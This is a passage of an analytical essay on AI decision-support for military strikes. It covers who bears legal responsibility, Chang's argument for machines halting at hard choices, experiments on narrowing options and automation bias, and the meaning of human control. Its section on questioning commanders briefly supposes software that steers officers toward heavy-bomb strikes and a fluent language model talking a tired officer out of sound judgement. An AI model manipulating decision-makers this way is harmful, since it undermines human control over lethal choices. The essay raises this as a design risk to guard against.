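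Convicting the commander would be much harder. The Rome Statute requires an intentional attack, launched knowing that the civilian harm would be clearly excessive. A footnote in the International Criminal Court's *Elements of Crimes* adds that this knowledge requires the accused to have made the value judgement. On one reading, a commander who never asked whether six deaths were too many did not have the necessary knowledge, even with all the figures on the screen. Another reading would let a court infer the knowledge from those figures. If the first reading is right, the design has the perverse effect of making commanders safer from prosecution the less weighing they do.

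The people who approved the weights considered how much a civilian life counts, but they knew nothing about this strike. Criminal responsibility is conceivable in an extreme case. If an official set w at 0.1, so that ten expected deaths cancelled one point of advantage, and knew that commanders would launch whatever passed, this would look a lot like ordering unlawful attacks. With a lower limit of 3, a prosecutor would have a very weak case. A superior could also be responsible for failing to act, for instance after seeing months of reports that the filter was letting excessive strikes through.

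The developer is the least likely to face a criminal court. The International Criminal Court tries only individuals, and it can normally convict a person of assisting a crime only if they acted for the purpose of making it easier to commit. A programmer who carelessly leaves a building out of a database has no such purpose. Depending on the country, national law might allow a civil claim against the company or let the government recover money under its contract.

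Responsibility is even harder to assign when the estimates are wrong. Suppose the commander chooses C, expecting one death, and twelve people die because the software missed a shelter. If the expectation was reasonable, the strike may have been lawful, and then even the state has not broken the proportionality rule. The state's defence would be much weaker if it had found in testing that the software tends to miss shelters. The commander may not have known this, but an armed force should not be able to make a strike lawful by withholding the test results from whoever launches it.

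To establish any of this, an investigator would need to know what was on the commander's screen, which options the system had removed, and who had approved the range. The December 2025 draft would require states to have internal procedures for investigating possible violations involving autonomous weapons, but it does not cover decision-support systems. An armed force could still save every list, including the removed options, so that an investigator could see whether the commander who launched A could have launched C.

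## What a human adds when no option is better

A saved list would show an investigator that the commander could have launched C instead of A, but not why a person had to make that choice. If neither strike is better than the other, a program could select one in a fraction of a second, and nobody could say it had selected the wrong one. Ruth Chang, whose small-improvement argument supports the idea of parity, makes the most direct argument for having a person choose in such cases.

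### Chang's case for stopping the machine

In *Human in the Loop!* (2024), Chang accepts that machines will make more and more choices for people, and does not want to ban this. People already stay "in the loop" when, for example, they must activate a weapon, can abort its decision, or supply the weights for a formula. Chang proposes that designers also build machines to recognise hard choices, meaning choices between options on a par, and hand those to people.

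1. Some options are on a par.
2. If the chooser is uncertain about the options, cannot compare them, or is applying a vague standard, tossing a coin is always intrinsically permissible.
3. If the options are on a par, tossing a coin is never intrinsically permissible.
4. Comparing the options further cannot settle the matter either, so the chooser has to commit to one of them.
5. Only a person can commit.
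6. A machine that reaches a hard choice should therefore "halt its processing and await human input".

Chang (2017) explains in *Hard Choices* what it means to commit to an option. Most reasons come from facts outside the chooser, such as a lawyer's higher salary. When those reasons leave two careers on a par, a person can commit to one by putting their will behind one of its features, such as the intellectual excitement of philosophy, and this creates a new reason to become a philosopher. People can also drift into an option without committing to it. Cheng's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*, which covers a 2025 talk by Chang, reports that Chang thinks a machine can predict how someone would commit but cannot commit for them.

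The word "intrinsically" limits Chang's argument to the relation between the options. Saving time is an extrinsic reason, so the argument does not rule out a coin toss when the target would escape while the commander thinks. This is a large exception for strikes, because armed forces want software most when time is short.

Step 2 is also doubtful for strikes. Chang compares deep uncertainty to a choice between two black boxes, but a commander's uncertainty is rarely that complete. A commander who is unsure who is in the apartment block has a reason to look again or hold off.

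Even if step 2 is right, the system cannot apply it, because it cannot determine from the scores of A and C whether the two are on a par, whether the right exchange rate is unknown, or whether "excessive" is vague. On Chang's view, a machine must stop in the first case but could toss a coin in the other two. A cautious designer would have to make it stop in all three.

The philosopher Kangyu Wang rejects step 3 as a general rule. In *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025), Wang quotes Chang's line about halting and argues that someone torn between holidays in Lisbon and Barcelona may happily toss a coin. This seems right about holidays, but Wang agrees that a coin toss is often inappropriate for grave choices.

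### Goodman's hard limit

Goodman goes further, claiming that parity sets a hard limit on what AI can decide. A machine-learning system needs an objective function, a formula that reduces everything good and bad about an outcome to one number, and one number cannot represent parity. Goodman concludes that AI will never be able to make some choices, however good the technology becomes, and that delegating them to AI is "not only impossible, it is unconscionable".

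A program with a fixed w can easily choose between A and C, so "impossible" is an overstatement. If the two are on a par, neither the program nor a person can show that this w is correct.

A system also does not have to use a single number. Wang sketches a machine that contains several scoring formulas with slightly different weights. If they all give the highest score to the same option, the machine ranks that option first. If they disagree, it reports a hard choice. The permitted range works in much the same way, with one formula at each end. Wang has not tested the idea, and it would be harder to apply where nobody has reduced each option to two figures. But it suggests that a machine can detect a hard choice without being able to settle it properly, and Chang's proposal only requires the machine to detect one.

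On whether a machine could learn to commit, Wang says no known technology lets an AI agent revise its own objectives as people do. Systems that modify their own goals do so within limits people have designed. This may change, but an armed force should not want a targeting program that decides for itself how much a civilian life counts.

Goodman's word "unconscionable" needs a separate argument, and the main example, an algorithm that recommends job applicants, does not provide one for the commander. Researchers have proposed more than twenty mathematical definitions of fairness, and no algorithm can generally satisfy all of them, so people have to commit to one. But they do this when they design the system, and the algorithm then applies their choice to every applicant. By the same reasoning, the official who sets w could make the human commitment for an entire armed force, and the commander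 at the screen would not have to commit to anything.

### Whose commitment counts

Chang's usual examples are careers, homes and partners. Someone who commits to philosophy instead of law has to live as a philosopher, so it makes sense for their own will to settle the matter. That reason does not apply to a commander who commits to the surer hit, because the risk falls on the people who live in the apartment block.

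In a February 2026 Cherwell interview titled *Ruth Chang*, Chang compares a machine that settles hard choices to parents who choose their child's career. The parents may choose well, but the child loses the chance to decide who to become. This comparison doesn't transfer well to strikes. The residents next to the command post have no say in which bomb is used, whether a program or a commander selects it, so keeping the program out of the decision doesn't give them a choice.

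Medical decisions are a closer parallel. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Hard choices, Fredkin's paradox and is ethics a waste of time* (2018) applies Chang's view to treatment decisions in which relieving suffering, supporting life and respecting parents' rights may conflict. The people deciding have to commit to caring about some of these values more than others. The parallel is still imperfect, because doctors and parents should choose for the patient's sake, while a commander who chooses the heavy bomb does not do so for the sake of the neighbours.

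The state could make the commitment instead. *Should We Leave It to AI to Make Our Hard Choices?* (Kozlovski, 2023) extends Chang's idea to companies and societies. A society may have to decide, for example, whether to put its worst-off members first. Similarly, a state could commit to accepting less certain hits to spare civilians. Its officials could then build that commitment into the range for w, leaving the commander less to decide.

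If the state leaves the commitment to each commander, their choices can work against each other. Suppose one commander accepts five more expected deaths to gain 20 points of advantage, while another in the next sector gives up 30 points to avoid three expected deaths. The trades work out at 4 and 10 points per death, so a range from 3 to 12 permits both. Neither commander made a bad choice, but if each had done the opposite, the force would have had 10 more points of advantage and two fewer expected deaths. Commanders in the same campaign therefore have a good reason to share a commitment.

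*The Parity Model*, from Oxford's Faculty of Law, describes a project that may go in the other direction. Goodman, Chief Innovation Officer at the US Department of Defense, leads the project, and Chang and the computer scientist Stuart Russell are also involved. They want to develop personalised algorithms that recognise the hard choices facing senior American and British commanders in war games and real operations. These would help commanders by referring to values instead of preferences or "command protocols". The project is at an early stage, and it is unclear whether the values would be the commander's own or the state's. If they are the commander's own, two officers in the same campaign could easily end up like the pair in the example.

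### Picking and choosing

Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser's *Picking and Choosing* (1977) distinguishes choosing from picking. People choose when they decide based on reasons, and pick when they are strictly indifferent between the options, like a shopper taking one can from a row of identical soup cans.

A commander who has decided on the small missile and has two identical ones can only pick one arbitrarily. But A and C are very different, because A offers 40 more points of advantage and is expected to kill five more people. The commander would be strictly indifferent between them only if he or she thought exactly 8 points of advantage offset one death, and hardly anyone's judgement is that precise.

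But if A and C are on a par, the commander is not choosing in the full sense either, because there are reasons for each and none shows that one is better overall. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (Kozlovski, 2025) illustrates the problem with a meal-planning program that recommends a banana instead of a pear because the banana is creamy. That is a reason to pick the banana, but the pear is sweet, and the program does not explain why it favoured creaminess over sweetness. Similarly, a commander who says "A was the surest way to destroy the post" has given a reason for A but has not explained why that reason settled the choice over the reasons for C.

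Ullmann-Margalit later returned to such cases in *Opting*, which deals with decisions so big and personal that they transform the person who makes them. That applies more to choosing a career than to choosing a bomb. *Difficult Choices* (Ullmann-Margalit, 2007) does apply to a strike, because it describes choices that typically have weighty consequences and involve a clash of values. It points out that standard rational choice theory cannot account for such difficulty, because if the aim is to maximise some value, a choice can only be hard to calculate. A planning system with one fixed w treats every strike as if calculation were the only difficulty.

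In Chang's terms, the commander can still either commit or drift. Drifting in a headquarters might mean taking the first plan on the list, or the one that worked yesterday. Goodman, citing the philosopher Hannah Arendt, regards drifting as a serious moral failing when the stakes are high. But whether the commander commits to A or drifts into it, the click is the same. An armed force that wants its commanders to commit would have to ask them for more than a click, such as a one-sentence explanation of why the surer hit is worth five more expected deaths.

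### A dilemma for the final choice

If the estimates are right, every strike in the set is lawful, and none is better than another, then the commander's choice cannot make the strike more or less justified. Any of the strikes is as defensible as the others, whether a person or a machine selects it.

The system may produce the wrong set of options, for example by removing a better strike or keeping an excessive one. In that case, human judgement should have come in before the commander was involved, when people supplied the estimates, wrote the legal tests or set the range.

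Chang could reply that the choice matters even when the set is correct, because committing to A gives the commander a new reason to launch it. This is plausible for careers, but for strikes it would mean that a commander could strengthen the case for killing six people by caring more about the command post. The relatives of the dead are owed a justification, and the commander's own will cannot improve it.

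A public promise is different because other people can rely on it. If a government has announced that it will accept weaker effects to spare civilians, C may be better than A. But then the set was wrong, because the system should have removed A.

The choice may also matter for later strikes. Cheng reports Chang's view that what people do in hard choices shapes the values they hold afterwards. An armed force whose commanders always launch A will probably come to put certainty first.

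Software could make this effect much stronger. In the hiring system that Chang's team is studying, people who settle a hard choice also help shape the algorithm for later cases. A targeting system that learned this way might treat a single choice of A over C as evidence that w is below 8. If it then narrowed the range to match, the next commander would see only A, and a choice made by one tired officer would have become policy. Records of past choices are worth keeping, but any change to the range should be a separate decision by someone with the authority to make it.

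### What the commander might still add

The best reason to keep a person at the end is that nobody knows in advance whether a particular set of options is correct, and the commander may have information the software lacks. The commander can use it to correct an error only if the right option is still on the list. For example, a commander who hears that refugees have tripled the number of people in the area can switch to C, which is still on the screen. But if the commander knows that the workshop near strike D's impact point closes at night, that knowledge doesn't help, because the system has already removed D.

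Letting a person choose from a correct set also does no harm, apart from the time it takes, because every option is equally justified. If the set is wrong, the person may catch the error or make things worse. For example, if the system wrongly keeps E, a commander might launch it, whereas a program using any fixed w from 3 to 12 would never choose it over A. Designers may also be less careful if they assume that the commander will catch their mistakes.

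The power to reject every strike on the list is more useful to a commander than the power to choose among them, because choosing is worthless when all of them are bad. Rejecting excessive strikes prevents a serious wrong. If the strikes were acceptable, rejecting them may waste a military opportunity, but it does not normally break the law.

Keeping a human also makes someone responsible for the decision. Kozlovski distinguishes three senses of responsibility. A person is accountable if they can deserve blame for the decision, and answerable if they can explain and justify it. The decision is attributable to them if it reflects their values. The choice of A over C is attributable to the commander, because it reflects a willingness to accept five more expected deaths for a surer hit. The commander can explain that trade, but cannot explain why D is missing unless the system reports the reason.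 If D is missing because of a database error that the commander had no way to discover, blaming the commander would be unfair.

Making a commander responsible for the choice may still improve the decisions made before it. A commander who has to sign for six expected deaths has a motive to ask for a better plan, though this helps little if there is no way to get one.

In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, Danaher argues that it is sometimes welcome for no one to be responsible for such a decision, and that one advantage of autonomous machines is that they make some of these gaps possible. Wang makes the related point that randomising partly releases people from accountability by breaking the link between their reasons and the result. If a hospital has one liver and two equally suitable patients, sparing the doctor the choice can be humane. A strike is different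 because the attacker can usually decline to launch it. Having to answer for the deaths is also one of the few things that might make a commander hesitate, which sometimes protects civilians.

### Two errors in handing over the choice

A machine that passes hard choices to people can err by presenting a clear case as a free choice or by settling a hard case itself.

A system that removes only dominated options will often make the first mistake. Wang's example is a choice between preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake. Neither dominates the other, because each offers something the other lacks, but nobody would find the choice hard. Similarly, a system without a range for w would present strike E as one of several reasonable plans, and a commander who trusted the filter might launch it.

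The second mistake is typical of a system that adds up weighted scores. With w fixed at 5, A scores 60, B 50 and C 45, and the commander sees only A.

Widening the range makes the second mistake rarer and the first more common. A range avoids both only if it happens to match the exchange rates that really are reasonable. The second mistake is usually harder to correct because the commander doesn't see it happen. The first is easier to catch if the screen shows what would be gained and lost by choosing one plan over another. E looks much worse with "Five more points, four more expected deaths" beside its name than with a green tick.

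Wang warns that passing every hard choice to a person can defeat the purpose of automation, and says this is probably true of military uses, among others. A self-driving car, for example, cannot stop and wait for advice at every difficult moment. Kozlovski adds that if hard choices are common, a system that never makes recommendations in those cases would be much less useful.

These objections are weaker for most planned strikes. If the software stops and no human responds, no bomb falls, whereas a car that stops responding on a motorway is dangerous. The workload may also be manageable. If a force plans 1,000 strikes in a day, one in ten involves a hard choice, and each hard choice takes a commander 20 minutes, the total is about 33 hours of work, which three officers could cover in twelve-hour shifts. If all 1,000 were hard, the force would need 28 officers. The objections are stronger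 for defence against an incoming missile, because people could die during a delay and there may be no time for anyone to deliberate.

### Tests of real judgement

Kozlovski gives an example of a commander who clearly exercises judgement. Soldiers mutiny over unpaid wages, poor conditions or overlong service, and the commanding officer has to balance justice against expedience, and deterrence against reconciliation. Kozlovski thinks it would be absurd to calculate the best response. But this officer can also choose an option nobody has suggested, such as paying half the wages at once and promising the rest by Friday. The commander with three plans may not have that freedom.

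Four questions help distinguish this kind of judgement from selecting an item on a list, and an armed force could check the answer to each in an exercise.

The commander might want to add an option, such as carrying out strike A an hour later, when most residents will have left for work. If the system can evaluate the new plan and compare it with the others, the commander can improve the set. But the commander is limited to what the planners thought of if adding a plan means sending a request to a contractor.

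A button that lets the commander refuse every option is not enough if refusing requires a long report and a call to a superior, while approving takes one click. The organisers of an exercise could test this by including a list on which every strike is plainly excessive, such as several ways to attack a lone sentry in a crowded market, and counting how many commanders refuse.

The commander should be able to see which plans the system removed and why. A one-line reason for each would be enough. With three hundred plans, nobody will read every line, so the commander should also be able to search the list, for instance for all the night strikes.

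The most demanding question is whether the commander could give a reason that would have changed the result. If the commander reports that the workshop closes at night, someone should be able to check this, correct the estimate and rerun the comparison, and D should return to the list. A comment box does not meet this requirement if nobody reads it until after the strike. Insisting that the target is very important, without correcting a fact, should not restore a strike.

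The answers also depend on how much time the commander has. Kozlovski suggests that people who see several reasonable options may become less inclined to contest what a system recommends. Time pressure would make this worse. If it takes ten minutes to confirm that the workshop is closed, a commander with forty seconds cannot bring D back, even if the software allows it.

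## Whether narrowing the options improves human choices

A commander might add little to a choice among equally good strikes but still make fewer mistakes when choosing from three plans than from three hundred. Experiments can test this, and the one closest to this arrangement used a game about forest fires in which an AI agent limited the available moves and people chose among them.

### The wildfire game

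Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, recruited 1,600 people online to play ten rounds each of a firefighting game, or 16,000 rounds in all. The board is a ten-by-ten grid of forest tiles, some of them on fire. On each turn the player puts out one burning tile, and the remaining fires may spread to healthy neighbours, more easily where the trees are dense. A fire the player doesn't put out dies after three turns. Burnt tiles never recover, and the player's score is the number of healthy tiles left at the end.

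The AI agent had learned the game in 150,000 practice rounds. On each turn it scored every burning tile by how well the rest of the round should go if the player put that fire out. The system then used the scores to limit the player's choice:

1. It rescaled the scores so that they ran from 0 to 1, with the best tile at 1.
2. It subtracted a margin, also between 0 and 1, from the best score.
3. It let the player choose any tile that scored at least that much, and faded the others.

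With a margin of 0.1, the software keeps a tile that scores 0.93 and removes one that scores 0.88. A margin of 0 leaves only the tile the agent scores highest, so the player has no choice, while a margin of 1 leaves every burning tile. The software also added a small random boost to the score of every tile except the best. This made the results change smoothly with the margin, which helped the researchers' search method find the best margin in fewer rounds.

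People did best with margins between about 0.08 and 0.12, when they performed 29.65% better than people playing without help and 2.31% better than the agent playing alone. These percentages are roughly reductions in the number of tiles lost. If people without help lost 40 of the 100 tiles, people with the system would lose about 28 and the agent alone about 29.

On those figures, the agent playing alone would have achieved about 94% of the improvement. The human players added something, and a statistical test makes chance an unlikely explanation, but they added much less than a reader would infer from the headline figure of 30%. The researchers also seem to have used the same rounds to choose the best margin and to measure its lead, which tends to exaggerate a lead as small as 2%. But several other margins also beat the agent, so the result is probably not a fluke.

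### Why a middle margin can win

A margin between 0 and 1 can do better than either extreme because the agent's scores are only estimates. At 0 the player can't correct the agent's mistakes, and at 1 the player is free to make worse ones. Suppose the scores are typically wrong by about 0.05. If two tiles score 1 and 0.97, the agent could easily have them in the wrong order, and a person who picks the lower one loses little even if the agent was right. If they score 1 and 0.4, the agent is almost certainly right, and a person who picks the lower one loses a lot. A narrow margin lets people choose among tiles with close scores and excludes those that score much lower.

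This explanation is plausible, but Straitouri and colleagues did not test it, and they leave open what determines the size of the gain. They point out that, with the right margin, people should do at least as well on average as either the agent or people without help. This is because a designer can always choose a margin of 0 or 1. But the designer still has to find the right margin, which the researchers did by having people play 400 rounds at each of about 40 settings.

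The players saw the same board as the agent. A commander may know things that the software does not, for example that refugees have just arrived, so the human contribution could be larger in a headquarters than in the game. It could also be smaller, because the players had only one goal and knew exactly how to measure it.

### Naming pictures from a shorter list

The wildfire system grew out of research on a simpler task, naming what is in a picture. *Improving Expert Predictions with Conformal Prediction* (2022) proposed giving people a short list of possible answers, called a prediction set, and requiring them to choose from it. The usual alternative is to show people the computer's single best guess, but they often don't know when to trust it.

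The method for building the list is called conformal prediction. The designer takes pictures whose correct labels are known and checks how highly the computer scored those labels. The designer then uses these scores to set a cut-off low enough that the list should contain the correct label for, say, 95% of new pictures. The less certain the computer is about a picture, the more labels tend to pass the cut-off, so the list may contain one label or several.

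The 2022 proposal relied on simulations. *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) then tested it with 2,751 people, who gave 194,407 answers about 1,200 distorted pictures. Each picture had 16 possible labels, such as chair, bear and truck. People without help were right 76% of the time, and the computer's first guess was right 84.8% of the time.

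Some participants had to choose from the list, while others could also pick "Other" and give a different label. Those restricted to the list did better at every setting that worked reasonably well. This surprised the researchers, because being able to give another label should help when the correct one is missing from the list.

Their explanation is that people with that freedom rarely found the correct label when it was missing from the list. More often, the correct label was on the list and the person still got it wrong. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (2024), which looks for the lists that help people most, cites the same comparison. But this explains only part of the difference, because some of the people who got it wrong presumably chose another label on the list, and restricting them to the list would not have helped.

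Lists can also help people who are free to ignore them. Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, ran a randomised trial with three tasks: recognising an object shown for about a fifth of a second, naming the emotion in an online comment, and deciding what kind of thing a name refers to. For each task, 50 people worked without help, 50 saw the computer's top three answers, and 50 saw a list that was longer when the computer was less confident. Both kinds of list contained the correct answer about equally often.

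In every task, people answered correctly more often with the lists that varied in length than with the lists of three. In the emotion task, they were right 59.1% of the time with the varying lists and 55.4% with the top three labels. When the researchers lengthened the varying lists from an average of 2.49 labels to 2.77, accuracy fell to 56.9%. The lists did not consistently make people faster.

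Always showing a commander three plans would therefore probably be a poor design. An admissible set also varies in length, but its length would not signal quite the same thing as the length of these lists. A single label indicates high confidence, and a commander could easily read a single strike the same way when it may only mean that somebody chose a narrow range of exchange rates.

The trial also suggests that people may not always improve on the computer's choice. In the emotion task, the computer's first guess was right 67.2% of the time, while people with its help were right 59.1% of the time. The same was true in the task about names, where the computer's first guess was more accurate than people with its help. In the object task, people with help were more accurate than the computer overall, but for some objects that it recognised poorly, such as bandages and buckets, its lists tended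 to make people less accurate than they were without them.

### People who would have been right without help

Restricting the options can raise people's average accuracy and still cause some mistakes. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) defines harm as a case in which a person would have been right without the system but is wrong with it.

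Suppose someone would name 760 of 1,000 pictures correctly without help. The system leaves the correct label off the list for 50 pictures, including 30 the person would have named correctly, so it forces 30 mistakes. If the shorter lists also prevent 100 other mistakes, the total rises to 830 correct answers, which looks like a clear success even though the system caused harm in 3% of cases.

In the researchers' data, every setting that restricted people's choices at all caused some harm. There was also a trade-off between accuracy and harm, and the most accurate settings exceeded the researchers' 1% limit on the rate of harm.

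Their method can estimate the harm before anyone uses the system. It takes answers that people gave without help and counts the cases in which the person was right but the list would have left out the correct label. The estimate is valid if shortening a list never makes people worse as long as the correct label stays on it. Researchers cannot check this assumption for an individual decision, because a person who has already judged a case cannot judge it afresh with a different list. Under a weaker assumption, which researchers can test, the method gives only upper and lower limits on the harm, and these are often far apart.

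The same could happen to a commander if the system removes strike D, which the commander would have rightly chosen because the workshop next door closes at night. A low average rate of harm would not be very reassuring if the mistakes were concentrated in one place, such as a district with outdated population records. The method also counts every mistake equally, which may be acceptable for pictures of chairs and bears but not for strikes.

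### How a restricted choice feels

People's accuracy in a short experiment does not show how they will work after months of choosing from the options a machine leaves them. *Give Me a Choice* (Faas, Bergs and colleagues, 2024) examined how people respond to having their options narrowed, using 274 participants who supervised a simulated delivery drone.

Each person watched ten 40-second videos in which the drone ran into trouble, such as strong wind or a low battery. They then had seven seconds to choose an action, such as flying higher or landing at once. Everyone saw six actions, but depending on their group, they could select all six, four, two or only one. The system greyed out the rest. In the first nine videos, one action saved the drone, and every group could select it. In the tenth, the drone crashed whatever people did.

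| Measure | Only one selectable action, compared with more | Two, four and six selectable actions compared |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling of autonomy | Lower than in every other group | No clear difference |
| Feeling that the work is meaningful | Lower than with two or six | No clear difference |
| Motivation | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Workload | Lower than with four or six | No clear difference |
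| Correct decisions | More than in every other group | No clear difference overall |
| Speed | Faster than every other group | No clear difference |

The people with one action made more correct decisions because the researchers had made sure that action was the right one. If the system had sometimes left them only a wrong action, they would have crashed the drone. The results on autonomy and meaning are more informative. The gap between having one action and having several grew during the experiment, even though people spent only about ten minutes making decisions. Motivation did not differ, but Faas and colleagues suspect that it might over a longer period.

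A separate analysis found that in the first round, people with six actions to choose from were about 15 percentage points less accurate than people with two, but by the ninth round they had caught up.

Among participants who could choose between at least two actions, those who felt more autonomous also made better decisions. Each extra point on the seven-point autonomy scale was associated with about five percentage points more correct answers. This does not establish that feeling autonomous improves decisions, because participants learned after each choice whether they had saved the drone, and saving it repeatedly may well have made them feel more in control.

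The most worrying result for a commander is that two actions were enough to restore the feeling of autonomy. Faas and colleagues warn that designers could exploit this by offering choices that matter little in practice. If its software recommends only one plan, an armed force could add a second with a slightly different approach angle, and the commander would probably feel freer without gaining any real discretion. Surveys in which officers say they feel in control are therefore weak evidence that they have control. The participants could at least see the greyed-out actions, whereas the commander in the three-plan system does not know what the software removed.

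### What carries over to strikes

The fire game has an agreed score, the number of healthy tiles left at the end, and the players and the agent were both trying to make it as high as possible. This let the researchers judge which group did better and find the best margin.

Nothing comparable exists for the choice between strikes A and C. After launching A, an armed force can check whether the radios went silent and how many people died, but not whether the extra advantage was worth the extra deaths. Unless it first decided what counts as the best choice, it could run the same exercise 16,000 times and still not know which margin led to the best choices.

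An armed force could supply the missing score by fixing the exchange rate w at a single value. Applied to the five strikes and the option of not striking, with a margin of 0.1 and no random boosts, the wildfire rule then gives very different lists:

| Value of w | Highest score | What the commander sees |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | A | A and E |
| 8 | A and C, tied | A, B and C |
| 12 | C | C |

At w = 8, the rule happens to give the same list as the method that compares strikes across the whole range from 3 to 12. At w = 3, it leaves out C, which would probably kill one person, and includes E, which would probably kill ten. E is on the list because its score is close to A's, although A is better at every permitted rate.

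The rule can even bring back a dominated strike. Suppose w is 8 and a planner adds a disastrous option with 60 points of advantage and 35 expected deaths. If the software rescales the scores to run from the worst option to the best, the other scores end up close together and the rule brings back D, although B achieves more and kills fewer people. A designer who copied the rule for strikes would at least have to remove dominated options first.

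The margin also means something different in the two settings. In the game, the tiles left on the list are nearly equal in value by the agent's estimate, so a poor choice among them should make little difference. Strikes on a par need not be nearly equal in value. The choice between A and C matters a great deal to the people in the apartment block, even if neither strike is better.

The remaining benefit of narrowing the options is that it removes clearly bad ones. Removing D requires no agreed exchange rate, because B beats it under any sensible scoring. A and C also beat D at every rate from 3 to 12, so a commander who would have launched D does better with any of the three options that remain. The case for removing E is a little weaker, because only A beats it at every permitted rate. A commander who switched from E to C would do worse if the right rate were below 5.

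How much this helps depends on how often commanders would otherwise choose an option like D. The players in the fire game were members of the public who had just finished a short tutorial, and experienced officers should make fewer blunders at familiar work. But in the Air Force's DASH-3 experiment, where people faced unfamiliar problems under time pressure, fewer than half of the human plans were viable. A filter could prevent many mistakes in such conditions if its estimates are right.

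### Asking the commander first

A system could ask the commander to suggest a strike, or at least to say what a good one would look like, before showing its own options. Faas and colleagues mention a version of this among the methods researchers have suggested for encouraging more careful decisions. In that version, people see the AI's output only after making an initial decision.

The main advantage is that the commander can use what they know before the filter removes any options. A commander who knows about the workshop could have the estimate for D corrected before the software compares D with B. The commander might also think of a plan that isn't on the list.

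A commander can add a strike to the list, and it can go through the same legal tests and comparisons as every other strike. If B is better, the software can show this with the figures. Allowing additions seems to conflict with the finding that people named pictures better when they could not leave the list, but those who left it could give any answer, and nothing checked it.

Asking commanders first would also record what they would have done without the machine. The method for estimating harm needs this information, although for strikes it would work only where there is a right answer, as with the workshop's closing time. The record would also show whether the software kept removing plans that later turned out to be better than it had estimated.

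Asking commanders for their own option before showing them a list takes time. The human staff in DASH-2 needed 16 minutes to produce three plans, and a commander with forty seconds cannot plan from scratch. People can also become attached to their first idea and then look for reasons to keep it. Some commanders will type in the first thing that occurs to them if they know a list is coming.

### Questioning the commander's reasons

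The staff could also list the options themselves, and software could question the commander about the preferred one. If the commander picks A because the command post must not survive, the software might ask what the enemy brigade could do if its radios worked for another two days. If the commander picks C, it might ask what happens if the strike fails and the force has to attack again.

Such questions are most useful once only A, B and C remain, because further sorting cannot settle the choice but the answer to a question might. Suppose the commander checks and learns that the brigade has no fuel and cannot move this week. The staff might then cut their estimate of each strike's military advantage to a third of its former value. C would then beat both A and B at every rate from 3 to 12, making the choice clear.

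A program's questions can also steer commanders' choices. If it challenges every commander who picks C and never one who picks A, it will lead to more strikes with heavy bombs while appearing only to help people think. It should therefore ask equally hard questions about every strike, and the armed force should check whether commanders who change their minds nearly always move in the same direction. A fluent language model might also talk a tired officer out of a sound judgement. People who have to defend their choices may get better at defending them without choosing any better.

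Questioning doesn't remove bad options, so a commander who has never heard of B could defend D sincerely and articulately. Questioning would work better after a filter than in place of one. The software could remove the dominated strikes, show what it removed, and ask questions only about the rest.

None of the experiments above tested either alternative, but an armed force could do so without agreeing on the value of a civilian life. It could give three groups of officers the same problem and hide a fact, such as the workshop's closing time, in the intelligence file to make one strike clearly better. One group would see a filtered list, one would make a suggestion first, and one would answer questions about its choice. The organisers could then count how many officers in each group found D, even if the officers might never agree about A and C.

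## Automation bias when the machine offers several options

If most officers launch whichever of two strike options appears first on the screen, the person who set the order of the list has made much of the decision. This is a form of automation bias, but most tests of such bias would miss it, because officers may never agree on which option is better and neither choice is a mistake.

### Following bad advice and missing what the machine leaves out

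*Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, by Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan, describes two kinds of error. A person makes an error of commission by following a machine's wrong recommendation, and an error of omission by missing a problem that the machine did not report.

A commander who launches strike E because it is on the list, when the filter kept it by mistake, makes an error of commission. It is an error of omission if the filter removes D based on a wrong estimate and the commander never asks about it. A system that shows three plans and hides 297 gives the commander far more opportunities for errors of omission than for errors of commission.

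Researchers know much more about errors of commission. In a 1999 experiment by the psychologists Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, people watched a set of gauges while doing a tracking task, and an automated aid sometimes gave them wrong instructions. Cummings (2006) reports in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* that 39 out of 40 made errors of commission, although they could have checked the gauges.

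Professionals make these errors too. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the product, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Among inexperienced readers, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% when the suggestion was correct to 19.8% when it was wrong. Among very experienced readers, it fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

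Other studies find little or no automation bias. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, found that researchers disagree even about experts who receive the same type of advice. They also note that people in many of these studies could only accept or reject one recommendation, so the results provide little evidence about how people choose from a list.

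### An experiment with West Point cadets

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) provides the most relevant evidence on future officers. It compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 civilians of similar age and education.

Participants had to identify aircraft as friendly or enemy from the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds, they did ten rounds with part of the aircraft obscured and a time limit of seven or ten seconds. In most rounds, an AI system or a human analyst then suggested an answer, and participants could keep or change their own. The suggestions were right or wrong at random.

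The design and the civilian data come from an earlier study by Horowitz and Kahn, who surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries in 2022 and published the results in 2024. They found that automation bias varied with people's knowledge of AI in a pattern like the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little tend to be overconfident. Kahn and colleagues compared the cadets, who did the same task in May 2025, with the civilians who had attended university and were no older than 25.

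The main results cover only the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice.

| Response to AI advice | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice, as a share of all trials counted | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong advice, as a model estimate for trials with wrong advice | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Rejected correct advice, as a share of all trials counted | 44.4% | 45.1% |

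The first row looks low partly because it includes trials with correct advice, in which nobody could make this mistake. The second row is a better guide to how often people follow wrong advice. On either measure, the cadets did so less than half as often as the civilians.

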